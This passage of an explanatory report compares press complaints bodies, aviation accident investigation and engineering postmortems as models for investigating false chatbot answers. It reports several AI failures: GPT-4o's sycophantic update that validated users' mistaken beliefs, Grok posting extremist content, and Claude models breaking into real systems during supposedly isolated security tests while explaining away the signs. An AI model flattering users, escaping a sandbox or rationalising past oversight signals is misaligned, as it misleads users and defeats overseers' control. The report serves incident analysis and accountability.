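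IPSO never found out what had happened, but the trade paper Press Gazette did. *Telegraph declines to tell regulator how fake banker story got published* reported that a real journalist had interviewed a man by phone, through a public relations contact, and that the man had apparently given a false name. Putting the burden of proof on the publisher is a good way to assign responsibility when records are missing or withheld, and it would work against a chatbot company that kept no logs, but it does little to show how to prevent the next failure.

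Press councils have also begun to receive complaints about suspected AI errors. The Hull Daily Mail told homeowners that they could be fined under the "Street Naming and Numbering Regulation 1999", which does not exist. The reader who complained to IPSO believed that AI had generated the passage, while the newspaper said only that it had found the information online. The newspaper agreed to remove the article, as the reader had asked. Because mediation settled the complaint, IPSO did not rule on whether the newspaper had breached the code, according to HoldtheFrontPage's *Regional daily website posted guide to non-existent property law*. The public still doesn't know where the invented regulation came from.

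In March 2026, the German Press Council reprimanded Business Insider's German site for publishing an AI-written article under a woman's name (Deutscher Presserat, *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung*, 2026). The article was a first-person account of loneliness while working from home with a small child. The council found serious breaches of truthfulness, the duty of care and the duty to correct. The editors had deleted the text before the reprimand, but the council evidently did not count quiet deletion as a correction.

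Both councils treat AI as just another tool. In 2024 the German council added a sentence to its code that makes publishers responsible for all editorial content, however they produced it. Steigenberger explains in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards* that IPSO takes the same position. The councils therefore don't have to decide whether to blame the reporter, the newspaper or the model, and they can rule on an AI error without asking why the model made it.

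Many AI errors in the press never reach a council. In the cases on Press Gazette's running list, *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), the outlet itself usually corrects or removes the article, often after a reader or a rival publication notices something odd. The New York Times, for instance, took more than two weeks to correct a quotation attributed to a Canadian politician that was really an AI tool's summary of his views.

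### How many complaints succeed

IPSO received 6,534 complaints in 2025 and upheld 53, according to Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors' Code breaches in 2025*. Critics and defenders of IPSO can both cite these figures, because the upheld rate depends on which complaints are counted. IPSO investigated 555 complaints, or 364 after excluding 191 from people whose complaints it had set aside in favour of a lead complainant. It ruled on only 115 of the 364, since publishers settled 193 and complainants dropped the rest. IPSO therefore upheld 0.8% of the complaints it received, 15% of the 364 and 46% of those it ruled on. It prefers to report that 68% of investigations ended well for the complainant, which matches the upheld and settled cases as a share of the 364.

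The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* (2026) uses the lowest figure. The panel, a public body that assesses press regulators against a royal charter, concludes that IPSO acts more like a trade association than a regulator. IPSO has never fined a publisher or opened a standards investigation, its most serious kind of inquiry, and it has no power to demand an apology. Sparkes and Chivers, who campaign for tougher press regulation, add in *Untrusted and unaccountable* (2026) that IPSO dismissed 3,785 complaints at the first stage without publishing its reasons, and describe it as "controlled by the press itself". IPSO's *Annual Report 2024* presents the same arrangement as a virtue because it keeps government out of the newsroom.

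The low success rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Hundreds of people may complain about one article (The Spectator drew 469 complaints about seven articles), and many complaints do not describe a breach of the code. But complaints bodies, like newsrooms, miss errors that nobody reports. Press Gazette's *Express had most IPSO breaches in 2024* says the trade paper found around 100 articles from IPSO members containing fictitious information from dubious public relations firms.

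At the BBC, by contrast, viewers must complain to the broadcaster first, and appeals go to its own Executive Complaints Unit. During two weeks in May 2026, the BBC received 6,630 complaints and the unit issued 19 findings (BBC, 2026). One finding concerned an inaccuracy about Elon Musk in a news bulletin from eleven months earlier. The unit does sometimes rule against the BBC. In April 2026 it found a clear breach of editorial standards after the BBC broadcast a racial slur during a film awards ceremony, as reported in TheWrap's *BAFTAs N-Word Incident Deemed a 'Clear Breach' of BBC Editorial Standards*.

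People who remain dissatisfied can go to Ofcom, the regulator set up by Parliament. Ofcom can enforce standards for the BBC's broadcasts, but it can only give an opinion on the text on the BBC's website. Chatbots could easily fall into a similar gap, since most rules on accuracy were written for a particular medium.

### Accident investigators

Newspaper complaints bodies decide whether somebody broke a rule, while aviation investigators try to find out why an aircraft crashed. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the treaty under which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards, makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation and expressly excludes apportioning blame or liability. Prosecutors and injured passengers can still go to court, but only in separate proceedings.

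In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this work. Its independence from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, matters because poor regulation may have contributed to a crash. Unlike Dyson or the Columbia reviewers, the board can issue subpoenas. Federal law bars litigants from using its reports as evidence in a civil action for damages. The protection covers the board's conclusions about cause but not every fact its investigators collect. The board routinely publishes interview transcripts and other factual material.

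Annex 13 gives more protection to testimony. States should not release witness statements or cockpit recordings for purposes other than the investigation unless the competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to that investigation and future ones. England adopted a similar principle for patient safety in the Health and Care Act 2022, which created the Health Services Safety Investigations Body. The body generally may not disclose what staff and patients tell it, although the High Court can order disclosure in some circumstances. The idea is that a nurse will speak more freely if she knows her words won't reach her employer or a professional tribunal.

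This is very different from Dyson's review, which published extracts from interviews and criticized managers by name. The difference partly reflects the reviews' purposes. Dyson had to tell the public whether a journalist had deceived someone and whether managers had chosen to ignore it, which was hard to do without naming them. A review of why a chatbot gave an outdated ballot deadline rarely needs to name the engineer who set up the document search.

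Accident investigators also need technical help from the companies they are investigating, because nobody knows an aircraft as well as its manufacturer. The NTSB therefore makes the manufacturer, the airline and sometimes a union "parties" to the investigation. Their specialists help collect and interpret the facts, and they may propose findings, but the board's staff write the analysis and the board determines the probable cause. Lawyers, insurers and people representing claimants cannot take part.

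One drawback of this arrangement is that a manufacturer facing lawsuits has a strong incentive to steer investigators towards pilot error, and it sees the evidence as it comes in, while the victims' families must wait. The board tries to limit this risk by including parties with opposing interests, since a pilots' union will usually object if the manufacturer blames the crew. An investigation of a chatbot could do the same when the developer and the deployer are separate companies, because each would have a motive to check the other's account. If one company fills both roles, no party has that motive.

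Finally, these investigators follow up on their recommendations. The NTSB cannot order an airline or a regulator to change anything, but it publicly tracks each recommendation and records whether the response was acceptable. The Secretary of Transportation must respond to NTSB recommendations in writing within 90 days. Annex 13 sets the same deadline for states, which must report what they have done or explain why they will not act. Rolling Stone's editors could reject Columbia's advice the day it appeared, and nobody was responsible for following up a year later.

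### What independence requires and what it costs

Control over the questions, the evidence and the publication of findings seems to matter more than who pays, although critics of IPSO concentrate on payment. The BBC commissioned Dyson's review and appointed his solicitors, and his report was still severely critical. Payment is a greater risk when it recurs. A retired judge conducts a single review, but a standing body such as IPSO needs the same publishers to keep funding it, and they can leave if its rulings become too uncomfortable. Congress funds the NTSB, which avoids this problem but leaves the agency dependent on politicians.

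Outside investigators find it harder to get documents than to stay independent of whoever pays them. Columbia had the drafts because Rolling Stone offered them, while IPSO had no way to obtain the Telegraph's internal findings. Only a body with legal powers can count on getting documents that an organization wants to hide. Investigators without those powers can at least state publicly what the organization refused to provide, as Columbia did with the questions about legal advice and IPSO did in its ruling.

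Outside review is also slow. In 2025, IPSO took an average of 81 days to handle complaints that raised a possible breach. Fraser's took almost nine months, although the Telegraph withdrew its article within hours. Under Annex 13, the final report should come within a year of the accident if possible. Reviews this slow would not help a voter who has until Sunday to fix a ballot signature, so the company has to correct the answer and warn users long before outside investigators establish the cause.

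The expense limits how many failures can be examined this way. Columbia's reviewers worked without a fee partly because Coronel saw the case as valuable teaching material, and no university could do the same for every chatbot error. England's health investigators face a similar limit and choose the incidents from which the health service can learn most, rather than investigating every patient's complaint. For AI systems, a shortage of qualified reviewers may become a problem before a shortage of money. A reviewer needs to understand both how the model and its document search work and the subject of the false answer. Many of the people with the technical knowledge work for the companies under investigation.

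## The engineering model: the blameless postmortem

The engineers who run a chatbot can start investigating a false answer on the day it is discovered, because they already have the logs, the prompts and access to the people who made the last change. Software companies have a routine for such investigations, called the postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in its first book on keeping large online services running, explains when and how to write one.

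### Why engineers leave out blame

The person who knows most about a failure is often the one who typed the wrong command or approved the faulty change. John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described punishing that person as part of a cycle, reproduced in *Article by John Allspaw on Blameless Postmortems in Etsy with key takeaway*. Managers blame, shame or retrain an engineer who contributed to a failure. Other engineers then trust their managers less and leave out details that could get them into trouble. Managers lose sight of how people do the work, weaknesses stay hidden, and more errors follow.

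Google's rule is that a postmortem should identify contributing causes "without indicting any individual or team". Its writers assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, so they ask why that information was wrong or incomplete. Google also rewards candour. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, an engineer described how a release he had pushed took down a critical service for four minutes. He had reversed it at once, and his colleagues applauded and gave him two bonuses.

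The assumption of good faith is a working rule that can be wrong. BBC managers made roughly that assumption in 1996 when they believed Martin Bashir, who had lied to them. The assumption is much safer for an engineer who connected a chatbot to an outdated web page. There is little evidence that blamelessness makes services more reliable. Google is confident that its postmortems have led to fewer outages, but it gives no figures, and a company that takes postmortems seriously probably takes many other precautions that could also reduce outages.

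### What goes into a postmortem

Google tells teams to agree in advance on what will trigger a postmortem. Common triggers are a visible outage, any loss of data, an emergency step such as reversing a release, a slow recovery, and a monitoring failure, which usually means someone found the problem before an automated alert went off. Anyone with a stake in the incident can also ask for a postmortem.

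A chatbot that gives false answers keeps running normally, so most factual failures would not set off the first few triggers. The last trigger would catch nearly all of them, which is too many to review if one in eight answers about voting is wrong. A chatbot company needs its own triggers, such as several complaints about the same error or a single credible report of serious harm.

The table shows how a postmortem might look if a chatbot had given voters Arizona's old deadline for fixing a ballot signature. The details are invented.

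| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Impact | 10,000 of a million answers gave the old deadline; number of voters who relied on them unknown |
| Timeline | October 5: new document search goes live. October 19: first complaint. November 2: county clerk calls, and the team removes the old page |
| Contributing factors | Search ranked an old page above the new one; no test covered the rule; nobody read complaints for two weeks |
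| Detection | A county clerk, not a monitor |
| Actions | Search team adds the deadline to its pre-launch tests by November 6; support team forwards election complaints to an engineer within a day, from November 3 |

The *Postmortem Culture* chapter in Google's later workbook compares a bad and a good postmortem of the same outage. In the bad one, the only number is how long the problem lasted, and the team published it four months later. Its actions use vague words like "improve", and one is to make people less prone to error. In the good one, every action has an owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that someone can check. The team circulated it within a week, while memories were fresh. Google warns that people will invent their own explanation if they wait too long for one.

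### Several causes, not one

The outage in Google's example began when engineers took one rack of servers out of service. Software erased the rack's disks but failed at a later step, so they ran it again. By then the list of machines to erase was empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as a list of every machine of that type. Within minutes it had erased all of them worldwide. Few users noticed because Google had spare capacity elsewhere, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

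The bug was one cause, but the outage would not have happened without the second run and the lack of a limit on how many machines the software could erase at once. This is why Allspaw and other critics reject the search for a single root cause. Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that small faults produce a catastrophe only in combination, so singling one out is a mistake. Google still uses the term "root cause", but it asks teams to find every root cause, so the dispute is partly about vocabulary.

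If Google had blamed only the bug, the software could still have erased thousands of machines the next time something else went wrong. Google instead spent several weeks adding checks, and a similar incident three years later did far less damage. This is the best evidence in either chapter that follow-up actions work, although it is only one case and Google chose it.

When a review produces a long list of causes, the team still has to decide what to fix first. Where possible, engineers can remove the suspected causes one at a time and measure the effect of each removal.

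### OpenAI's over-agreeable update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their ideas too readily. This behavior, which researchers call sycophancy, is relevant to factual failures because a model that agrees with a mistaken user presents a false belief as true. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, is one of the fuller accounts an AI company has given of its own mistake.

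The problem began in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, the training software scores them, and the model becomes more likely to give high-scoring answers. The score combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness and safety. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, so this signal probably rewarded agreement, much as a reward for always answering can encourage guessing.

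Along with adding the new signal, the update changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new version then did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who talk to each model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the test results and user feedback, and later called this "the wrong call".

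OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt as a quick remedy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

By engineering standards this is a good postmortem. It was prompt, explained the mechanism and admitted that the company had overruled its testers. But it left some important gaps. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. Their article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users. According to three employees, that team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had written that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Both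 accounts could be literally true if nobody entered the concern in the formal results, but readers of the postmortem would not have known how specific the warning was.

The reporters also cast doubt on the remedy. OpenAI told users that the restored version was more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. The reporters also found that the company had come to treat the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT as an important measure, and that the new version had raised it. A blameless account doesn't need to name whoever approved the launch, but it should explain why the company gave good user numbers more weight than the testers' judgement.

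### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Before this episode, OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination, meaning fabricated or false statements, mainly to track progress. It then promised to treat hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests looked good and the problem was hard to measure.

OpenAI has improved its testing since then. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in July, the company collected conversations in which users had flagged factual errors and tested the new model on them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, made slightly fewer errors than its predecessor and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports a substantial further improvement on the same kind of test. These tests use past failures to check later models, as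 a postmortem should.

It is much less clear whether a bad result would stop a launch. The hallucination sections of both reports compare each new model with the last one, but OpenAI does not state an error rate at which it would have held back either model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also regenerated answers in past conversations to predict how the model would behave. It found less concealed uncertainty, but also some increases in other kinds of misbehaviour, none statistically significant. OpenAI judged the increases not "particularly high-risk", partly because fabricated facts remained very rare. That may well be right, but without a limit set beforehand, outsiders can't tell what result would have led to a different decision. In the Astra report, OpenAI calls some alignment tests "blocking", but those determine when its own staff may use the model.

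Weaker evidence points the other way. According to the AI news site Aigazine, OpenAI's own figures show that GPT-5.1 Thinking made incorrect claims in about 1.5% of cases, up from 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, before the rate fell to 0.8% with the next model. The increase did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.1, although OpenAI may have made the comparison only after the release. So OpenAI has kept the part of its promise about better testing. To show that it has kept the rest, it would have to publish a limit on false answers before a launch or describe a launch that it delayed because of them.

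### Anthropic's three bugs

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had become erratic. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's postmortem. Three faults had overlapped:

- Some requests went to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, this affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model.
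- A wrong setting on another group of servers corrupted some answers from three models, in one case for over a week.
- A compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions, mishandled the step that picks out the likeliest next words. This affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

All three faults lay in the machinery around the models, so a reviewer who examined only the weights would have found nothing wrong.

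The 16% figure understates how many people the first fault affected. A user on the programmers' forum Hacker News quoted the postmortem as saying that about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. After that, their later messages were likely to go there too. A fault that affects a modest share of requests can therefore affect a larger share of users, some of them repeatedly.

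Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules then slowed the diagnosis. The company explains, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison, 2025), that its engineers have only limited access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. They often couldn't see the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. A sensible compromise is to ask people who complain for permission to examine the conversation.

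Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public log of the incident, shows that by September 9 the company had fixed two faults, one of which had started on August 5. It thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped it find them. The full postmortem followed on September 17. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

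Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, quality checks in more places and better tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy. Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted by InfoQ, objected that Anthropic seemed to have no routine test of the small piece of code that had failed, and that its plan relied on broader evaluations of the whole model. His criticism is sound, because a narrow test can catch a fault that a capable model would otherwise mask by recovering from it.

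### Seven weeks of complaints about Claude Code

In April 2026 Anthropic published another postmortem about three overlapping faults, this time in its products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent to users |
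| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| System prompt limiting the length of messages | April 16 to April 20 | 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen, but later decided that it had sacrificed too much quality for speed. The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug caused the deletion to repeat at every later turn. The third had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic identified its effect by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a wider set of tests, which is a good way to measure the effect of each suspected cause.

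The bug in the second change got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments inside the company then made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic had begun looking into complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. This is hard because some users always believe a chatbot is getting worse.

Users still resented the wait. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's responses. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that the postmortem was constructive but had come roughly seven weeks after the first change. Anthropic had reversed that change on April 7 but didn't explain it until later. By then some users had decided that the company was hiding something, much as Google's engineers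 would have predicted.

More seriously, the April postmortem resembles the one from September. In both, Anthropic's tests missed a decline that users had noticed. The later faults arose in a different part of the system, so the resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic neglected the improvements it had promised. But the April postmortem never mentions those promises, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic made the improvements and they fell short, or never finished them. Google advises teams that see similar incidents to ask whether earlier actions are taking too long or were the wrong ones.

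### xAI's explanations of Grok

In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said in a post on X that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization and bypassed the usual review. It promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review process and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

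This explanation is nearly the opposite of blameless. It attributes the failure to an unnamed person who broke the rules and includes little about how one person could change the instructions of such a widely used product. Publishing the prompts was still useful because outsiders can see whether xAI has done it, though they can't be sure that the published prompts are the ones in use.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic claims and praised Hitler. xAI apologized and this time gave a more technical account. It said a software update had made Grok prone to echoing users' extremist posts, and it quoted some of the instructions responsible, including one not to be afraid of offending people. The update had been active for 16 hours, only two months after xAI promised constant monitoring.

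### Why people notice before monitors do

In most of these cases, users noticed a problem that the company's tests had missed. A large study of incidents in Microsoft's cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024 suggests that this is common (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*). People, such as customers and engineers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. The AI services' monitors also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

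The gap is probably due in part to how new the services were, since almost half were still in development or preview. But false answers are also especially hard to detect with monitors. One monitor in the study raised an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour. It would miss a chatbot giving a voter the wrong deadline, because the call itself would not fail.

The share of incidents that people noticed first, 38.3%, covers every kind of incident, and most were not about false answers. Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, about half involved slow or degraded service, more than a third involved failed deployments, and only 10.7% involved poor-quality responses. The share is probably higher for factual failures, because monitors are better at detecting a crashed server than a false sentence. The data come from one company and end in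 early 2024, so monitoring may have improved since.

Relying on people is also slower. The incidents they reported went to the wrong team more often than those the monitors detected, and took engineers longer to resolve.

The study also found that engineers often stop the symptoms without repairing the cause. Code bugs were behind 21.5% of the severe incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code. They used many other methods, including restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Stopping the symptoms is the right priority while users are getting bad answers, but interest in the cause may fade once the complaints stop.

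### What the published accounts leave out

An ordinary outage is easy to measure. Google's sample postmortem, excerpted in slides by Medrano Llama (2022), describes an imaginary Shakespeare search engine that was down for 66 minutes and lost an estimated 1.21 billion queries. A company can count lost queries from its logs, but to count the people a chatbot misled, someone has to judge which answers were false and find out who believed them.

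None of the AI companies published such a count. OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentioned that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week but did not estimate how many had received a bad answer. Anthropic's 2025 figures cover affected requests and users, but its April 2026 account has no comparable figures and no example of a faulty answer that damaged someone's work. A rough estimate from a sample of conversations, with its margin of error, would have been better than nothing.

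The accounts contain even less about harm. OpenAI acknowledged that sycophantic answers could cause distress and raise safety concerns, but it did not describe what had happened to any user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases can't be attributed to the April update, which was live for only a few days, and other versions were sycophantic too. OpenAI could hardly have known about most of them when it published its account on May 2. A postmortem written soon after an incident will usually miss harm that takes months to emerge, so the company has to update it later.

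Companies offered little or no redress. In April 2026, Anthropic reset the usage limits of all Claude Code subscribers, which partly made up for the usage they had wasted but did not help anyone who had already put faulty code into a product. In its two accounts, OpenAI offered no compensation and did not mention contacting people whose false beliefs ChatGPT had encouraged.

Finally, the companies seldom report publicly whether they did what they promised. At Google, engineers file each action from a postmortem in a central bug tracker, so colleagues can see which ones are still open. AI companies may well do the same internally, but the public sees only what they planned to do. OpenAI's promise about hallucination is a partial exception, because its later safety reports contain some relevant test results. Outsiders still have to search those reports for evidence, when the company could add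 a note to the original postmortem.

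## Can the cause of a false answer be established?

Engineers who write a postmortem assume that the failure has causes they can find. That assumption held in 2025, when Anthropic's engineers traced weeks of erratic answers to three faults in the systems that run Claude. But they were explaining a decline across many answers. A voter who received one wrong date wants to know why the chatbot gave her that date, and researchers disagree about whether such a question always has an answer.

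Some researchers treat a false answer like any other fault. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, describe how to investigate an AI system after an incident, much as forensic examiners investigate a seized computer. The possible causes they list include tampered training data, malicious instructions hidden in the input, a corrupted document store and an unannounced change of model. Others argue that some false answers are the normal output of a statistical model, so there may be no fault to find. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for this view in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

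### Errors that need no fault

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. The model was probably guessing, because it is unlikely that a training document gave all three dates as Kalai's birthday.

Kalai and colleagues offer a theory of why a model would write false statements even if its training text contained none. They compare writing a true statement with an easier task, sorting statements into true and false. Suppose the model sorts a mixture of statements, half true and half false, by accepting as true those to which it gives a high enough probability. They prove that, apart from some usually small corrections, the model's error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate when sorting. Where true and false statements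 look alike, the model sorts badly, so it must also write false ones.

No pattern connects a person to a birthday, so one date looks as plausible as another. The theory gives a minimum error rate for facts of this kind. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

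Each state sets its own voter registration deadlines, so knowing Ohio's doesn't help with Michigan's. Bot Mutiny reports that, in the study of seven AI products before the 2026 midterms, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. The dates could have come from an old page or from a guess, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

The proof behind the statistical view covers only models that have finished the first stage of training, before developers turn them into assistants. Kalai and colleagues think hallucination persists through the later stages mainly because common tests reward guessing, and they deny that it is inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger result, a proof by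 Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of false answers on every possible input, but that result has no bearing on whether a particular wrong deadline was avoidable.

Kalai and colleagues also accept that some errors have a definite source, such as falsehoods in the training text that the model repeats. So the two sides disagree more about how often an investigation will find a cause than about whether causes exist.

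### What evidence exists and how fast it disappears

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot on September 30 for the registration deadline. It tells her October 13, and she registers on October 9, but the real deadline was October 5. On Election Day, November 3, she discovers that she is not on the list, and by then much of the evidence of what caused the false answer may be gone.

Forensic examiners follow an "order of volatility", which means they copy a computer's memory before its disks because the memory disappears first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, from the most short-lived evidence to the most durable:

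| Evidence | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| 1. Processor memory, with the model's intermediate calculations | New requests overwrite it almost at once |
| 2. The assembled input: system prompt, question and retrieved documents | Disappears with the request unless someone logs it |
| 3. Traffic to and from search engines and other tools | Disappears unless someone is capturing it |
| 4. Memory of the server that runs the chatbot software | Recoverable in principle, but tools are immature |
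| 5. Logs of questions and answers | Survive if logging was on |
| 6. The document store used for retrieval | Changes whenever someone adds or removes a page |
| 7. Records of the system's actions and saved memory | Survive if the software keeps them |
| 8. The model's weights | Stable, but usually only the developer has them |
| 9. Training data and its history | Most stable, and often hardest to reach |

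For the voter's answer, the most useful item is probably the assembled input, which would show whether the model had received an out-of-date page. Even if the company logs it, the log may be deleted before anyone discovers the error. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. The invented voter learns of the error after 34 days, which is past that default. Some business customers also have agreements under which the developer stores nothing.

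Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for a set period and extend it when someone needs to investigate. They also recommend storing logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious. Voting questions asked before an election are a clear example. A few laws already require logs for some systems, but they may not cover an ordinary chatbot.

Ezell and colleagues wrote their guidance for AI agents, systems that use tools such as browsers to carry out tasks, but most of it applies to any chatbot with a search function. They sort contributing factors into three groups. System factors come from how the developer and deployer built the product, including its training data, system prompt and surrounding code. Contextual factors arise in the particular case, such as an ambiguous question or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are visible lapses in handling the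 task, such as overlooking a relevant input. They use the term "cognitive" only to describe behaviour, without assuming that the system has a human-like mind.

The voter's wrong deadline could involve all of these at once. Perhaps the search returned an old page, the system prompt contained no instruction to check dates, and the model overlooked a notice on the page that the law had changed. To test such possibilities, investigators need:

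- activity logs, which contain the system prompt, the user's messages, any retrieved pages, the model's written reasoning and its answer, all with timestamps;
- system documentation, including the exact model version, a log of recent changes, and settings such as the temperature and the random seed (the number that determines the software's "random" choices);
- information about tools, such as which version of the search tool ran, what it returned and any errors it reported.

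Ezell and colleagues propose that every incident report include the version and the non-sensitive settings. Complete logs can reveal private information, so companies would store them and give them to investigators on request.

### Who can reach the evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of investigator access. With white-box access, an investigator has the model's weights and training data, as its developer does. With grey-box access, the investigator has the logs, prompts and document store but not the model itself. A deployer that rents a model from another company is usually in this position. With black-box access, the investigator sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

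In the running example, an invented financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer links the behaviour to tampered training examples with high confidence. The firm finds a suspicious entry in its document store but shows, with medium confidence, that the entry alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour. A regulator without inside access can show only that the assistant behaves harmfully, and then learns that the developer has already updated the model.

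Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude from this that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the people first harmed to obtain. The hypothetical voter, for example, has at most a screenshot. Their conclusion is most convincing when the cause lies in training. If an old web page caused the error, the deployer may hold all the relevant evidence, and the voter's difficulty is that she must ask for it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their procedure across a set of real investigations.

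Outsiders who test a chatbot weeks later also can't be sure it is still the same system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties an answer to the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. Without one, a company could truthfully report that its chatbot now gives the right deadline, and nobody outside could check which deadline it gave in September.

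Investigators may not find the cause even with full access to the model and its records. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. In one of them, the model kept explaining away signs that it was on the real internet. Anthropic had the transcripts, the model and the training data, but found no single root cause for this biased reasoning.

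### Replaying the question

The simplest test is for reviewers to rerun the original question many times with the recorded input and settings. If a chatbot gives voters the wrong deadline 7% of the time, a reviewer who asks only once will probably get the right answer and may conclude that the voter misread the original answer. Even a set of 20 replays would contain no false answer nearly a quarter of the time.

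Suppose the deployer in the voter's case did keep the full input, and one of the retrieved pages gives the old deadline of October 13. Reviewers replay the question 200 times and get 14 false answers, or 7% (these and the following numbers are invented). Chance affects this figure too. The 95% interval, the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well, is 4.2% to 11.4%.

The replay also gives a first estimate of how many people the chatbot misinformed. If 40,000 people asked about the deadline while the old page was in use, about 2,800 of them got a wrong answer (range roughly 1,700 to 4,600). If the reviewers ran 2,000 replays and again found 7% wrong, the range would narrow to about 2,400 to 3,300.

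This estimate assumes that the voter's question was typical, which more replays of it can't test. Other people worded their questions differently or had mentioned an earlier year's election, and the search may have returned different pages for them. Replaying a random sample of the 40,000 questions, each with its own recorded input, would give a better estimate. Being misinformed also doesn't necessarily mean being harmed, because many people will have registered early or checked elsewhere.

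### Removing one ingredient at a time

A replay measures how often the error occurs but not why. To find out, reviewers change one ingredient and replay the question again. In the voter's case they remove the outdated page and leave everything else alone:

| Input | False answers in 200 replays | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 14 | 7% | 4.2% to 11.4% |
| Without the outdated page | 2 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |

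If the page made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance less than once in 200 such comparisons. The reviewers can therefore conclude with some confidence that the page made the error more likely under the recorded conditions. Reading the 14 false answers could strengthen the case. If they all gave October 13, the date on the page, that would suggest the page was the source, whereas 14 different dates would look more like guessing.

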